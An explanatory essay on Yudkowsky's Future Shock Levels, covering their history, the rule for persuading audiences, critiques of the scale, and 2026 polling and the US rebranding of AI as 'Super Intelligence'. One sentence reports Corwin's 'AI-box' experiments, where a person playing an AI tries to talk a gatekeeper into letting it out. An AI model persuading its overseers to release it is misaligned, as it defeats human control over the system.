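# Future Shock Levels and the Limits of Imagining the Future

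## What are the Future Shock Levels, and where did they come from?

The Future Shock Levels are a five-step scale that sorts ideas about future technology by how calmly a person can contemplate them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who was then about twenty, published the scale on his website in 1999. It runs from Shock Level 0 (SL0), the technology of everyday life, to Shock Level 4 (SL4), a future in which minds far beyond human ones remake the world. Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the SL4 future sooner and to recruit others to help. The scale helped him guess how much of that future he could describe to an audience without frightening them.

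The Future Shock Levels scale is a page of text with a joke about a possible fifth level, and it would interest only historians of the 1990s internet if not for its top level. Several of the people who wrote about that level also held that no human could imagine what lay past it. This makes it hard to interpret someone's calm about such a future, since they may have come to terms with it or may simply not be picturing anything.

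### Toffler, Good, Vinge and the Extropians

Alvin Toffler, an American journalist, coined the phrase "future shock" in the mid-1960s by analogy with culture shock, the confusion of a traveller among strangers. In future shock, people are confused because their own society changes around them. Toffler's 1970 book *Future Shock*, which made the phrase famous, is about the distress people suffer when they face too much change in too short a time. According to *How shocked will you be by the future?* (Hughes, 2011), Toffler argued that society was passing from an industrial to a "super-industrial" stage, that the pace would leave people disconnected and disoriented, and that most social problems were already symptoms of it.

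Toffler meant the medical language seriously when he called future shock a "real sickness" and "the disease of change", as Gioia recalls in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*. Gioia thinks the opposite of Toffler's forecast happened. In *From future shock to social foresight*, Slaughter (2001) wrote that the idea drew wide attention in the early 1970s but "never became intellectually respectable", though he allowed that it helped people voice a common worry about changing times.

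Yudkowsky could borrow the phrase "future shock" without taking a side in that dispute, because he changed what it refers to. Toffler meant the distress people suffer when their jobs and neighborhoods change too quickly, whereas Yudkowsky meant the shock of reading about an idea, which can happen before anything has changed. The speed of change also plays no part in his levels, which rank technologies by how strange they are and leave open how soon they might arrive.

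The top of the scale has different origins. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word Singularity for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and for the break in human understanding that he expected to follow. The strong version of that view, called the event horizon claim, is that humans can foresee nothing useful about what happens afterwards.

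People discussed these ideas together on the Extropians mailing list. According to Ben Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed*, the list grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and T. O. Morrow first published in 1988. They printed fifty copies, with articles on life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and many other topics. The mailing list followed in 1991. The Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* shows some of what newcomers had to learn. It has entries on cryonics, nanotechnology, when the Singularity will occur, and the word "posthuman", which means a being, descended from humans or built by them, whose abilities far exceed those of any present human.

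Yudkowsky was a regular there. In his notice *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he described the Extropians at their best as very intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He also passed on their complaints that the list had too little talk about what to do now, too many weak posts, and nobody with the resources to act.

Yudkowsky had been thinking about how to reach outsiders for some time. In November 1996, in a post headed *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, he told another subscriber that everyone on the list probably knew the arguments already, and that the question was how to "package our memes" in a short, attractive outline. (The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for an idea regarded as something that copies itself from mind to mind.) The scale grew out of the same concern. According to Hughes, Yudkowsky had talked with futurists of every kind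 and noticed that one group could calmly accept a technology that another found too far out.

### Unpredictable, unimaginable, incomprehensible

In September 1998, some months before the scale appeared, Vinge joined an argument about the Singularity on the Extropians list with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the writer Damien Broderick and several others. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) collects fifteen of the messages. The programmer Hal Finney wrote the first, under the subject line "Are posthumans understandable?" Finney (1998) questioned an analogy that he found attractive, that a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect. On this analogy, people can understand nothing about posthumans, because insects understand essentially nothing about people. The analogy is useful to examine because a reader who agrees with it can easily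 accept three different claims at once.

The mildest claim is that the future after the Singularity is unpredictable, meaning that we can describe possible outcomes but can't say which of them will occur. In an election between two candidates, for example, anyone can describe either victory in detail without knowing who will win.

A future is unimaginable when we cannot conceive of it in any detail, though we may be able to refer to it. Suppose someone asks a learned monk in 1400 what people six centuries later will carry in their pockets to talk to distant friends. He can refer to the device, because the question describes it, but he cannot imagine the glass screen, the radio masts or the monthly bill. With a telephone and a few years of schooling, however, he would understand it about as well as most of its owners do.

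Finney's ant is worse off than the monk. Human society is incomprehensible to the ant, meaning that it could not understand human society even if somebody showed and explained it. For example, an ant can walk across a tax return, but no demonstration could teach it what taxation is.

Unpredictable, unimaginable and incomprehensible are three different claims, and each needs its own argument. Something can be incomprehensible and still quite predictable, as when a dog waits at the door at six o'clock for its owner to return from a job the dog will never understand. And proving that nobody can predict what an ultraintelligent machine will do doesn't prove that nobody can imagine the possibilities, let alone that people would fail to understand the outcome if they lived to see it.

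Yudkowsky's scale grades shock, which is separate from how well someone pictured a technology beforehand. The monk might find the telephone terrifying or delightful, whether or not he had imagined it accurately.

### The five levels

The table gives the levels in condensed form, with most of the examples from Yudkowsky's page of 1999.

| Level | Technologies and prospects | People typically at ease with them |
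|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Modern technology as people use it in daily life, short of its frontiers | The "legendary average person"; most journalists and politicians |
| SL1 | Virtual reality; living to a hundred; the sort of novelty that *Wired* magazine covers | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medicine that abolishes death from ageing; travel between planets; major genetic engineering; "alien" cultures | The average science-fiction fan |
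| SL3 | Nanotechnology; AI equal to a human; modest gains in human intelligence; uploading; rebuilding the whole body; travel between galaxies | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The Singularity; ultraintelligence; Jupiter brains; Powers; rewriting the whole mind; posthumanity | Singularitarians, and hardly anyone else |

Transhumanists want to use technology to take human beings past their current biological limits. Singularitarians specifically want to bring about the Singularity. In his planning documents, Yudkowsky wrote that the ability to take the Singularity seriously is "90% of the definition" of a Singularitarian.

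Nanotechnology here means molecular-scale machines that build things by putting atoms where the designer wants them. The engineer Eric Drexler gave the word this meaning in the 1980s, before it came to mean things like stain-resistant coatings.

Uploading means making a working computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough that the model thinks and behaves as that person would. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) treats an upload as a sort of immigrant with practical needs. An upload with no world to interact with would likely go mad or attempt suicide. With even crude fingers and eyes or ears, it might find life worth living and earn a wage in work that needs only rough interaction, such as writing novels or doing mathematics. With better android bodies or virtual reality, it could do most other jobs and would miss its old body much less.

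A Jupiter brain is a computer with roughly the mass of a giant planet, all of it used for thinking. "Powers" comes from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where it refers to superintelligent beings that are somewhat like gods to ordinary civilisations. Yudkowsky used the word for the minds he expected a self-improving AI to grow into, and pictured them rebuilding the solar system molecule by molecule.

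The entries in the middle column change in kind near the bottom. Up to SL3, people can do without their bodies, put off death and travel between galaxies, but the minds that do all this are about as clever as the cleverest people alive now. The AI at SL3 equals a human, and the intelligence enhancement is modest. SL4 removes that limit on intelligence. Its entries involve rebuilding the mind, including its wants and feelings, rather than the body, and they are less like inventions than like an event and the beings who come out of it. Good's definition and Vinge's prediction apply only to SL4, so the question of an unimaginable future is a question about that level.

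In Yudkowsky's sense, a person can be at ease with a technology without being in favour of it. He was comfortable talking about nanotechnology, though he thought it the invention most likely to wipe out the human race. In *The Plan to Singularity*, a long strategy document that he revised into 2001, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a self-improving AI, because he wanted it to arrive before anyone could fight a war with molecular machines. He proposed survival stations in space in case it did not. His matter-of-fact tone about all this places him at the upper levels.

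### How far above the listener?

*The Plan to Singularity* also explains the purpose of the scale. Yudkowsky foresaw many audiences, including Silicon Valley tycoons, open-source programmers, Greenpeace, televangelists and truck drivers, and he wanted shock level to be one simple quantity that would stand in for most of the differences between them. He noted that it measures the technology people are comfortable with, not the most advanced technology they have heard of.

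Yudkowsky's general rule was to minimise jumps of more than two levels. He advised writers to reserve concrete SL4 scenes for readers at SL2 or above, and thought SL3 material was enough for magazines such as *Wired*. The general public was a harder audience because he thought a writer who stayed below SL3 could say little about the Singularity. He accepted that in the longer run the public might have to jump three levels.

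The rule rests on Yudkowsky's view that shock strengthens whatever reaction a person was going to have, good or bad. A little makes a reader curious, while a lot turns a sympathetic reader into a convert and an uneasy one into an enemy. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Memetics: The 10 Suggestions*, put this as a mock commandment to give the audience enough future shock to feel it, but not so much that it "runs screaming into the night". Too little shock also fails. An article about nanotechnology will bore readers already at SL3, so he suggested offering them something else, chiefly the idealism of the cause, which he thought most writers on the subject neglected in favour of trying to amaze readers.

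Besides publicity, he applied the idea of being at ease to choosing the board of his future institute. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the machine is almost ready to run and the board consists of funders who liked the sound of the Singularity but "never really adjusted, emotionally, to the concept". They lose their nerve and start meddling with the design. He wanted a majority of the board, and certainly its chair, to be people who would stay calm. But calm may not be the most important quality in a director at that point, because one who feels alarmed might have noticed a real problem.

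Yudkowsky had little evidence for the rule, and no measurement supports its limit of two levels. Based on the response to one of his websites, he estimated that it took at least a thousand actual readers to produce one useful recruit. He guessed that an audience already at SL2 or SL3 would do about ten times better, but admitted that he was unsure how the number varied with shock level.

The advice is also slightly inconsistent. Under the general rule, a writer may show SL2 readers concrete SL4 scenes, since the gap is exactly two levels. But a few paragraphs later he told anyone writing an introduction for SL1 or SL2 readers to include nanotechnology and AI and leave out Powers. He added that writers could ignore all these heuristics when circumstances called for it, so the rule is best read as a rule of thumb from someone experienced at persuasion.

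It also raises a worry about honesty, because it tells writers to hold things back. Yudkowsky answered with a principle he called "invariance under the whole story". An introductory article may leave out the scale of what the author expects, but the benefits, risks and moral structure it presents must still hold when the reader goes on to the full account. An author who expects Powers to take the solar system apart may therefore say that greater-than-human minds would help humanity, without specifying how. The same author may not describe in detail a few enhanced humans making scientific discoveries, because a reader who later learned the truth would rightly feel deceived. Yudkowsky conceded that presenting the attractive parts first could look like leading someone "down the garden path", but replied that readers who follow the links can second-guess the author. This defence does not cover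 readers who stop after the first article, and he expected that there would be some.

### Explaining uploading to someone at SL1

A programmer in 1999 who subscribes to *Wired* and is comfortable with virtual reality and the thought of living to a hundred is at SL1. Uploading is at SL3, two levels up, so the rule barely permits a friend to tell her about it. If the friend started by claiming that people will one day leave their bodies and live as software, the programmer would probably laugh or change the subject.

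It is better for him to start with the headset. A person in virtual reality already gets her sights and sounds from a computer, and she remains herself throughout. He can then move to the step between, SL2, where medicine keeps replacing worn-out parts so that nobody has to die of old age. Replacing hearts and hips raises no difficulty, so he can ask about replacing a small patch of damaged brain with something that does exactly what the old cells did. She may hesitate here, which shows him where her level ends.

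Now he can describe the upload itself. Someone records a brain's structure in enough detail to build a working model of it, which a computer then runs. He might follow Hanson and keep the example familiar, with an upload that has clumsy mechanical fingers and a novel to finish.

She will almost certainly ask whether the model would feel anything. Hanson expected that doubt and replied that the model must at least act as if it feels, since it must act as the original brain would, and that many people will therefore believe that it does. The friend should admit that this leaves her question open, because it is a claim about behaviour and about what people will come to believe.

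He saves for another evening everything that follows if uploading works: copying the upload a million times, running it a thousand times faster, and letting it redesign its own mind until nothing recognisably human remains. The last belongs to SL4, three levels above her. Invariance still applies, though. If he believes that uploads would soon redesign themselves, he may leave that out for now, but he may not promise her that they would remain the same novelists and mathematicians for ever.

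He could skip talking about the headset and the hips with a science-fiction fan. He would need several conversations with someone at SL0, and under Yudkowsky's rule he should think hard about whether to begin.

### Who took it up

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler had helped to found to promote nanotechnology, announced the scale to its readers in an undated notice. Yudkowsky was one of the institute's Senior Associates. The notice called the scale, "or one very like it", a key tool of "memetic engineering", meaning the deliberate design of ideas so that they spread. It invited readers to find the highest level they could face with "calm acceptance", and added that they had probably picked the right one if the levels below seemed boring and the levels above looked flaky. The institute said that it endorsed no level as correct, but then explained how careful wording could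 "move people up the scale", for instance by making SL4 ideas friendlier to newcomers. It is hard to see why anyone should want to move people up if no level is more correct than another.

Yudkowsky had written the scale for authors who needed to judge an audience, but in the notice the audience used it to judge itself, as readers of FM-2030 had done a decade before. The futurist Fereidoun M. Esfandiary had taken that name partly to mark the year in which he hoped to turn one hundred. Like Yudkowsky's scale, his *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) placed people by their fitness for the future. It consists of twenty-five self-tests with titles such as "How Fluid Are You?", "How High Tech Is Your Attention Span?", "How Family Oriented Are You?" and "How Immortality Oriented Are You?", ending with "How Transhuman Are You?".

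FM-2030 used many separate tests to ask about a whole way of living, including money, ritual, emotion and power. Yudkowsky asked only how people react to one kind of idea, and placed everyone on a single scale. FM-2030 was also open about which direction he thought was better, and his concluding chapter is about accelerating the reader's "Rate of Personal Growth". Yudkowsky's scale also runs from bottom to top, and he placed himself at the top, but someone who thought SL4 was a delusion could use his rule equally well to work out whom it would frighten.

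The scale's most lasting legacy was SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky founded in 2000 for people who could discuss the Singularity, self-improving AI and the risks of both without stopping to explain the basics or calm anyone down. It was named after the shock level members were expected to have reached. An earlier, separate list, the Singularitarian list of April 1999, admitted members by application, covered only practical projects, and expressly excluded debate about the Singularity itself.

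Such debate took place on SL4, where members argued over AI strategy and decision theory. One member, Justin Corwin, reported on his "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays an AI that can communicate only by text and tries to talk another person into letting it out. The conversation later moved, mostly to LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky started in 2009. By the early 2010s SL4 had long been silent. A member proposed formally closing it, and by his count LessWrong was about a thousand times as active. Few people answered, and the old subscribers who did cared mainly about keeping the archive online.

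*Society in Motion* (Rising, 2008), the notes to a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents the five levels alongside Toffler's book, the source of the phrase "future shock", as a "taxonomy of extremity of future shock". The notes then turn to questions like Toffler's, such as whether people suffer from future shock as they would from a disease. Rising's version of the levels replaces nearly all the particular technologies with types of person: at SL2 the science-fiction fan "obsessed" with futuristic technology, at SL3 the transhumanist who wants to become it, and at SL4 the advocate for whom the whole world becomes it.

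Yudkowsky meant his levels to describe which ideas no longer shocked people, which is different from which ideas they were obsessed with, advocated or believed. By October 2000, he was already remarking in a list post, *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, that just about everyone used the levels for what fascinated people. Peter de Blanc's LessWrong post *shock levels are point estimates* later treated them as degrees of belief in powerful technologies. A commenter objected that he could talk comfortably about any scenario, however wild, without believing that it would happen.

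## Does the scale measure one thing, and how has it aged?

### Calm, fascination and belief

In October 2000 Alex Future Bokov, a subscriber to the Extropians list, suggested that Extropians and New Agers might both score high on the shock scale, and that only the Extropians kept their fanciful ideas in check with critical thinking. Yudkowsky replied that New Agers score very low. He had meant the levels to measure what people can consider calmly, so someone at SL2 should think about SL2 technologies "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at about SL minus three because they "can still be impressed by pyramids".

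Most people had come to use the levels for whatever fascinated them, and Yudkowsky accepted this. He wrote that he generally let the audience decide such things, and that he should probably revise his page to match at some point.

Calm and fascination can rank the same people in opposite orders. A surgeon may be calmer than a student at the sight of an open chest, while the student is more fascinated. Belief differs from both. A patient may fully believe her diagnosis and still be distressed by it, and a horror writer may be comfortable with vampires without believing in them.

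The self-test in the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* mixes calm, belief and fascination. Readers look for the level they can face with calm acceptance, then check the answer by noticing whether the lower levels seem boring and the higher ones flaky. Boredom is a lack of fascination, and "flaky" is a judgement about what is likely to be true. An engineer who can discuss uploading without discomfort, thinks that nobody will ever do it, and spends her weekends absorbed in virtual reality would be at SL3 by calm, somewhere lower by belief, and at SL1 by fascination. Hughes added open-mindedness as another possibility in 2011, when he described the levels partly as what people are "willing to consider".

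The confusion matters in practice because Yudkowsky's rule about not jumping more than two levels only makes sense if the levels measure how calmly people react to an idea. A writer who judges an audience by its beliefs will avoid discussing uploading with the engineer, who would have enjoyed the argument. If he judges by fascination, he may mistake a newcomer's excitement for experience and give her more than she can comfortably handle.

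### De Blanc's puzzle

In *shock levels are point estimates*, Peter de Blanc read the levels as degrees of belief. He took it as true that people consider the higher levels more correct, and that careful thinking and exposure to ideas tend to move a person up. He argued that these two claims together make shock levels "an example of human insanity", meaning a flaw in how people reason.

His reason is a rule of probability. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she gives molecular manufacturing a 20% chance, and thinks there is a one in four chance that a book she is about to read will raise her estimate to 50%. In the other three cases, the book must lower her estimate to 10% on average, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. If she expects the book to raise her estimate on average,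 she should raise it before she starts reading. A rational person's estimates should therefore follow a random walk over the years, with no direction she could have predicted, but de Blanc observed that shock levels mostly go up.

He blamed the habit of imagining a single future. Someone who pictures only the most likely outcome will include every technology she thinks more than 50% likely and leave out the rest. Most ideas for future technologies fail, so a person who knows little about them should give each one a low probability, and her picture will then contain no new technology. De Blanc's example has two futurists estimating what people will develop within a hundred years.

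| Technology | Ignorant futurist | Knowledgeable futurist |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | 20% | 70% |
| Faster-than-light travel | 20% | 8% |
| Psychic powers | 20% | 1% |
| Perpetual motion | 20% | 1% |
| Average number expected | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Number left after rounding to yes or no | 0 | 1 |

The expected number of technologies is 0.8 for both futurists. But when they round each probability to yes or no, the ignorant futurist predicts that none of the four will arrive within the century, while the knowledgeable one predicts molecular manufacturing. People then classify the ignorant futurist as SL0 and the knowledgeable one as SL3.

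A commenter calculated the full distribution, assuming that the four technologies are independent. The ignorant futurist gives a 41% chance to none of them, 41% to exactly one and 18% to two or more. The knowledgeable futurist's figures are 27%, 66% and 7%. So the ignorant futurist, whom everybody would place at SL0, puts more than twice as much probability on the wild futures with two or more of these technologies, even though she never pictures them.

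De Blanc concluded that if people imagined many futures instead of one, every shock level except SL4 would disappear. His brief reason was that SL4 concerns the implications of one powerful technology, superhuman intelligence, while the lower levels concern the sum of many. He presumably had the totals in mind. In the example, learning raised one probability and lowered three, and the changes cancelled out. With only one technology, there are no other changes to cancel out a rise, so a person who comes to think superhuman intelligence is more likely does expect a more radical future. Under the rule about drift, though, she still shouldn't be able to predict that her estimate will rise.

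Several readers answered that de Blanc was analysing the wrong thing, because the levels concern emotional reactions. One compared them to a fear of heights. A person can rationally predict that this fear will fade if they stand at the edge of a cliff every day for a month. This seems right about the 1999 scale, and it resolves the paradox as it applies to calm.

 Calm can grow predictably with practice, whatever happens to a person's beliefs.

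For belief, other commenters asked who considers the higher levels more correct. Alice at SL4 thinks that Bob at SL0 gets closer to the truth with every step up, and Bob thinks the same of every step down by Alice. De Blanc had partly conceded this in a note above the post, where he admitted that it contained the mind projection fallacy (treating a feature of one's own mind as a feature of the world) and left readers to find it. Alice may also be able to predict how Bob will change his mind because she has read things that he hasn't. The rule forbids Bob to predict which way his own beliefs will drift, and there is little sign that people at SL0 expect to move up.

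Predictable drift can still be a sign of bias. One reader pointed out that programmers with decades of experience keep underestimating how long a program will take, so their estimates rise throughout a project. Another suggested that people resist the evidence and concede a little at a time, which would produce the same upward drift without any rounding.

De Blanc offered no data for his claim that shock levels mostly go up, and his thread contains a counterexample, someone who had stopped being a Singularitarian but was still comfortable with the ideas. People who lose interest in the Singularity also tend to leave the places where others discuss it, so the members who remain will mostly see each other move up. In March, a slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected. That is weak evidence of de Blanc's error, because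 they had all been watching the same technology over the same few years, so their answers count as one observation rather than many independent ones.

### One ladder or several?

Even if everyone agreed to measure calm, five numbered levels would make sense only if people become calm about technologies in roughly the same order. In the 1940s, the American sociologist Louis Guttman worked out what such an order requires. In a cumulative scale, or Guttman scale, anyone who says yes to a harder item also says yes to all the easier ones. Height fits this perfectly, since everyone taller than 180 centimetres is also taller than 170 and 160. You can then work out exactly which items a person accepted from their total number of yeses.

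To test the Future Shock Levels this way, a researcher could take one technology from each level above zero, say virtual reality, a cure for ageing, uploading and Jupiter brains, and ask people whether they can think about each one calmly. Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible patterns of answers, but only five fit a cumulative scale: no to everything, yes to virtual reality alone, yes to virtual reality and the cure for ageing, yes to everything except Jupiter brains, and yes to everything. The researcher would then count how many answers would have to change for every respondent to fit one of those five patterns. By Guttman's usual standard, at least 90% of the answers should fit without changes. With 200 respondents and 800 answers, up to 80 answers could need changing.

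The test is easier to pass than it looks. If nearly everyone is calm about virtual reality and hardly anyone is calm about Jupiter brains, the answers to those two questions will fit the scale almost automatically, so the researcher needs to ask about technologies that divide the respondents.

Nobody seems to have run this test on Yudkowsky's levels, though it would be easy to do, and there are reasons to think the levels might fail it. A devout physicist may be comfortable with the idea of a mind vastly greater than any human one, because she believes in God, and still recoil from genetic engineering (SL2). A programmer who would happily work beside an AI equal to himself (SL3) may find it sinister to want to abolish death from ageing (SL2). Yudkowsky himself was inconsistent about space travel. His message of October 2000 gives "galactic exploration" as an example of SL2, but his 1999 page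 puts travel between planets at SL2 and travel between galaxies at SL3. The example in the message was offhand, and exploring a single galaxy falls somewhere between the two, but he had no criterion for deciding where it belongs.

Yudkowsky also provided the most awkward case for the scale. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), he described trying to invent a better world in which he would feel as out of place as Benjamin Franklin would in the twenty-first century. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he included it. People in this world hide the textbooks and consider it rude to talk about science in public, because doing so spoils the pleasure of discovery. None of this requires technology that Franklin lacked. Yet it shocked Yudkowsky, who had spent a decade calmly discussing the disassembly of the solar system, and he doubted that he could have posted the idea behind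 this world to a transhumanist mailing list even as a joke.

So the scale leaves out a large source of shock, changes in how people live and what they value. The technologies it includes look more like several short ladders than one long one. It is hard to imagine someone who is calm about an ultraintelligent machine but shocked by one that merely equals a human. Travel between planets surely comes before travel between galaxies, and replacing a hip before replacing a brain. Each of these ladders might pass Guttman's test separately. A writer using the two-level rule would then need to know where the audience stood on the relevant ladder, which a single number could not show.

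### The view from the top

The scale puts its author at the highest level, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. SL0 is the "legendary average person", and SL4 is a handful of Singularitarians. The joke about New Agers at minus three puts a rival group of enthusiasts below the average person. Yudkowsky's definition of the levels doesn't imply that higher is better, but the numbering makes it easy to think so, and de Blanc took it for granted. If the levels were numbered in the other direction and called degrees of lost alarm, the same answers would look like a symptom.

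People who read about the Singularity every day on a mailing list would have become calm about it whether or not it was ever going to happen. A similar scale for ghosts might place people who would be terrified to meet one at level 0, and mediums who believe they regularly talk with the dead at level 4. The mediums would be calmer because they have had more practice and spend time with others who find it normal, but their calm has no bearing on whether ghosts exist.

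In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky himself called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs, though he didn't apply this warning to his scale. He thought a really good future would shock people from the present, since real moral and social progress tends to offend the people it leaves behind. But most possible changes make things worse, and only a few of the things that make us uncomfortable do so because they are improvements.

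Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose that ten of 1,000 possible futures are better than the present, and that nine of those ten would shock us, as would 900 of the other 990. Then a better future has a 90% chance of being shocking, but only nine of the 909 shocking futures, about 1%, are better. Someone who defends a proposal by pointing out how much it upsets people has confused these two figures. It would be just as wrong to reject a proposal because it is upsetting, since in this example that would mean rejecting nine of the ten improvements.

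### The 1999 list in 2026

Of the advances that Yudkowsky put at SL1, virtual reality headsets have been on sale to the public for about a decade, and living to a hundred is still uncommon. Most of SL2 has yet to arrive. People still die of ageing, and no one has travelled much farther than the Moon. Genetic engineering has come furthest. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, and doctors can now treat sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's own cells.

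Nobody has built Drexler's molecular machines or uploaded a person, both of which are SL3 technologies. In 2024 researchers published a map of the connections between the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and getting from a map to a working model would still take much more work.

AI equal to a human is also on the SL3 list, and by 2026 people were seriously arguing over whether it had arrived. The entry doesn't specify which human or which tasks, so the argument may be hard to settle. Either way, AI has plainly advanced ahead of most of the technologies in SL2. This is a problem for anyone using the list today, though not a failed prediction, since the levels carry no dates. A program that holds a conversation and writes working software would have struck most readers in 1999 as close to SL3. In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026,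 51% of Americans said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about.

Yudkowsky described SL0 as the technology of everyday life, so its contents change over time, while the other levels are mostly fixed lists. When people begin to use a technology from an upper level, it moves to SL0 and doesn't have to pass through the levels between. The public began using thinking machines, for example, when a company put a chatbot on a website. Hardly anyone had led them there by way of virtual reality and life extension, as the friend does with the programmer who reads *Wired*.

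Most of those who have commented say SL4 is still empty. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the latest models as extremely good at particular things but nowhere near superintelligence as experts describe it. Others expect it soon. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was close and urged leaders not to hand society over to it, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

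### What Americans told pollsters

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought that a writer could hardly mention SL4 to the general public. Pollsters now ask about it routinely. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* (2023) reported a YouGov poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, published another survey in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025). The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette carried out that survey through online interviews by text message and panel, weighted to match the population, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The firm asked voters about superintelligent AI again in September 2026, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the results.

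Other polls from autumn 2026 covered AI more generally. They include CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

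| Source and date of poll | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Regulation to prevent superintelligence | 63% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Superhuman AI | 64% against developing it until proven safe, or at all |
| Mousicos, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed; 61% expect humans to keep little or no control |
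| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | AI in general | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Future AI | 73% concerned that it could threaten human survival |
| The Pulse of NH, autumn 2026 | US adults | Risks from the growth of AI | 33% see a high risk of human extinction |
| Los Angeles Times, autumn 2026 | US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

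The 64% in the 2025 survey combines two different opinions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% of adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while 34% would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute had an interest in the result, since it released the poll alongside a public statement it had organised calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Still, the other two polls about superintelligence also found majorities against it. The polls can't show whether opposition is growing or shrinking, because each used a different question and the 2026 survey covered registered voters instead of all adults.

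Much of the variation comes from wording. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, while only 33% in the Ipsos poll rated the risk of extinction as high. People can be concerned about a risk they consider unlikely, as a parent may be about a plane crash. Yudkowsky wanted to measure something closer to concern, and de Blanc something closer to a rating of risk.

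None of these pollsters asked whether the idea of superintelligence shocks people, and opposition is a poor measure of shock. Yudkowsky himself now opposes building it. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but nobody would place him below SL4 for that. The 58% may include both people frightened by an idea they have just heard of and people who decided against it after years of thought.

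The 2026 survey does show that an SL4 idea can reach ordinary voters in one sentence. Respondents learned that superintelligent AI means AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, and most of them had an opinion. By Yudkowsky's rule, this was a jump of up to four levels. But answering a survey question takes little imagination, and a respondent can oppose "AI smarter than humans at nearly everything" without trying to picture what it would do.

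### A new name for AI

In September 2026 the United States government adopted "superintelligence" as an official term, but with a different meaning, as a new name for AI. President Donald Trump announced on 22 September that he wanted to rename AI, complaining that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). About a week later he signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

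Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition of "Super Intelligence", which covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines that as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. An email spam filter almost certainly qualifies, though it falls far short of Good's ultraintelligent machine, which would have to surpass every human at everything. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition and to consider whether it should go beyond the old one, so the meaning may change again.

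The White House adopted the new name. Giella reported that it then launched several initiatives to promote "super intelligence", including a competition for children to explore the technology. Trump called the name "a much more accurate term", but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and needed a little care.

Meanwhile, members of Congress were using the word in its older sense. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced companion bills that would ban artificial superintelligence, with penalties of up to twenty years in prison, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Under the definition in Trump's order, such a ban would also apply to spam filters. Giella found that some federal agencies kept writing "AI" anyway. The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* quotes Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the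 University of Melbourne, who doubted that the new term would last and thought it exaggerated what current systems can do.

If the name does stick, Americans will soon be used to hearing about super intelligence, but only because the term will have come to include SL0 technology, not because the country has moved up to SL4. Similarly, people accepted "nanotechnology" once the word was applied to products like stain-resistant trousers, and this left them no better prepared for Drexler's molecular machines. Pollsters will have to define super intelligence every time they use the term, as Bryson Gillette did, or they won't know whether respondents are thinking of a mind beyond all human ones or the program that drafts their emails.

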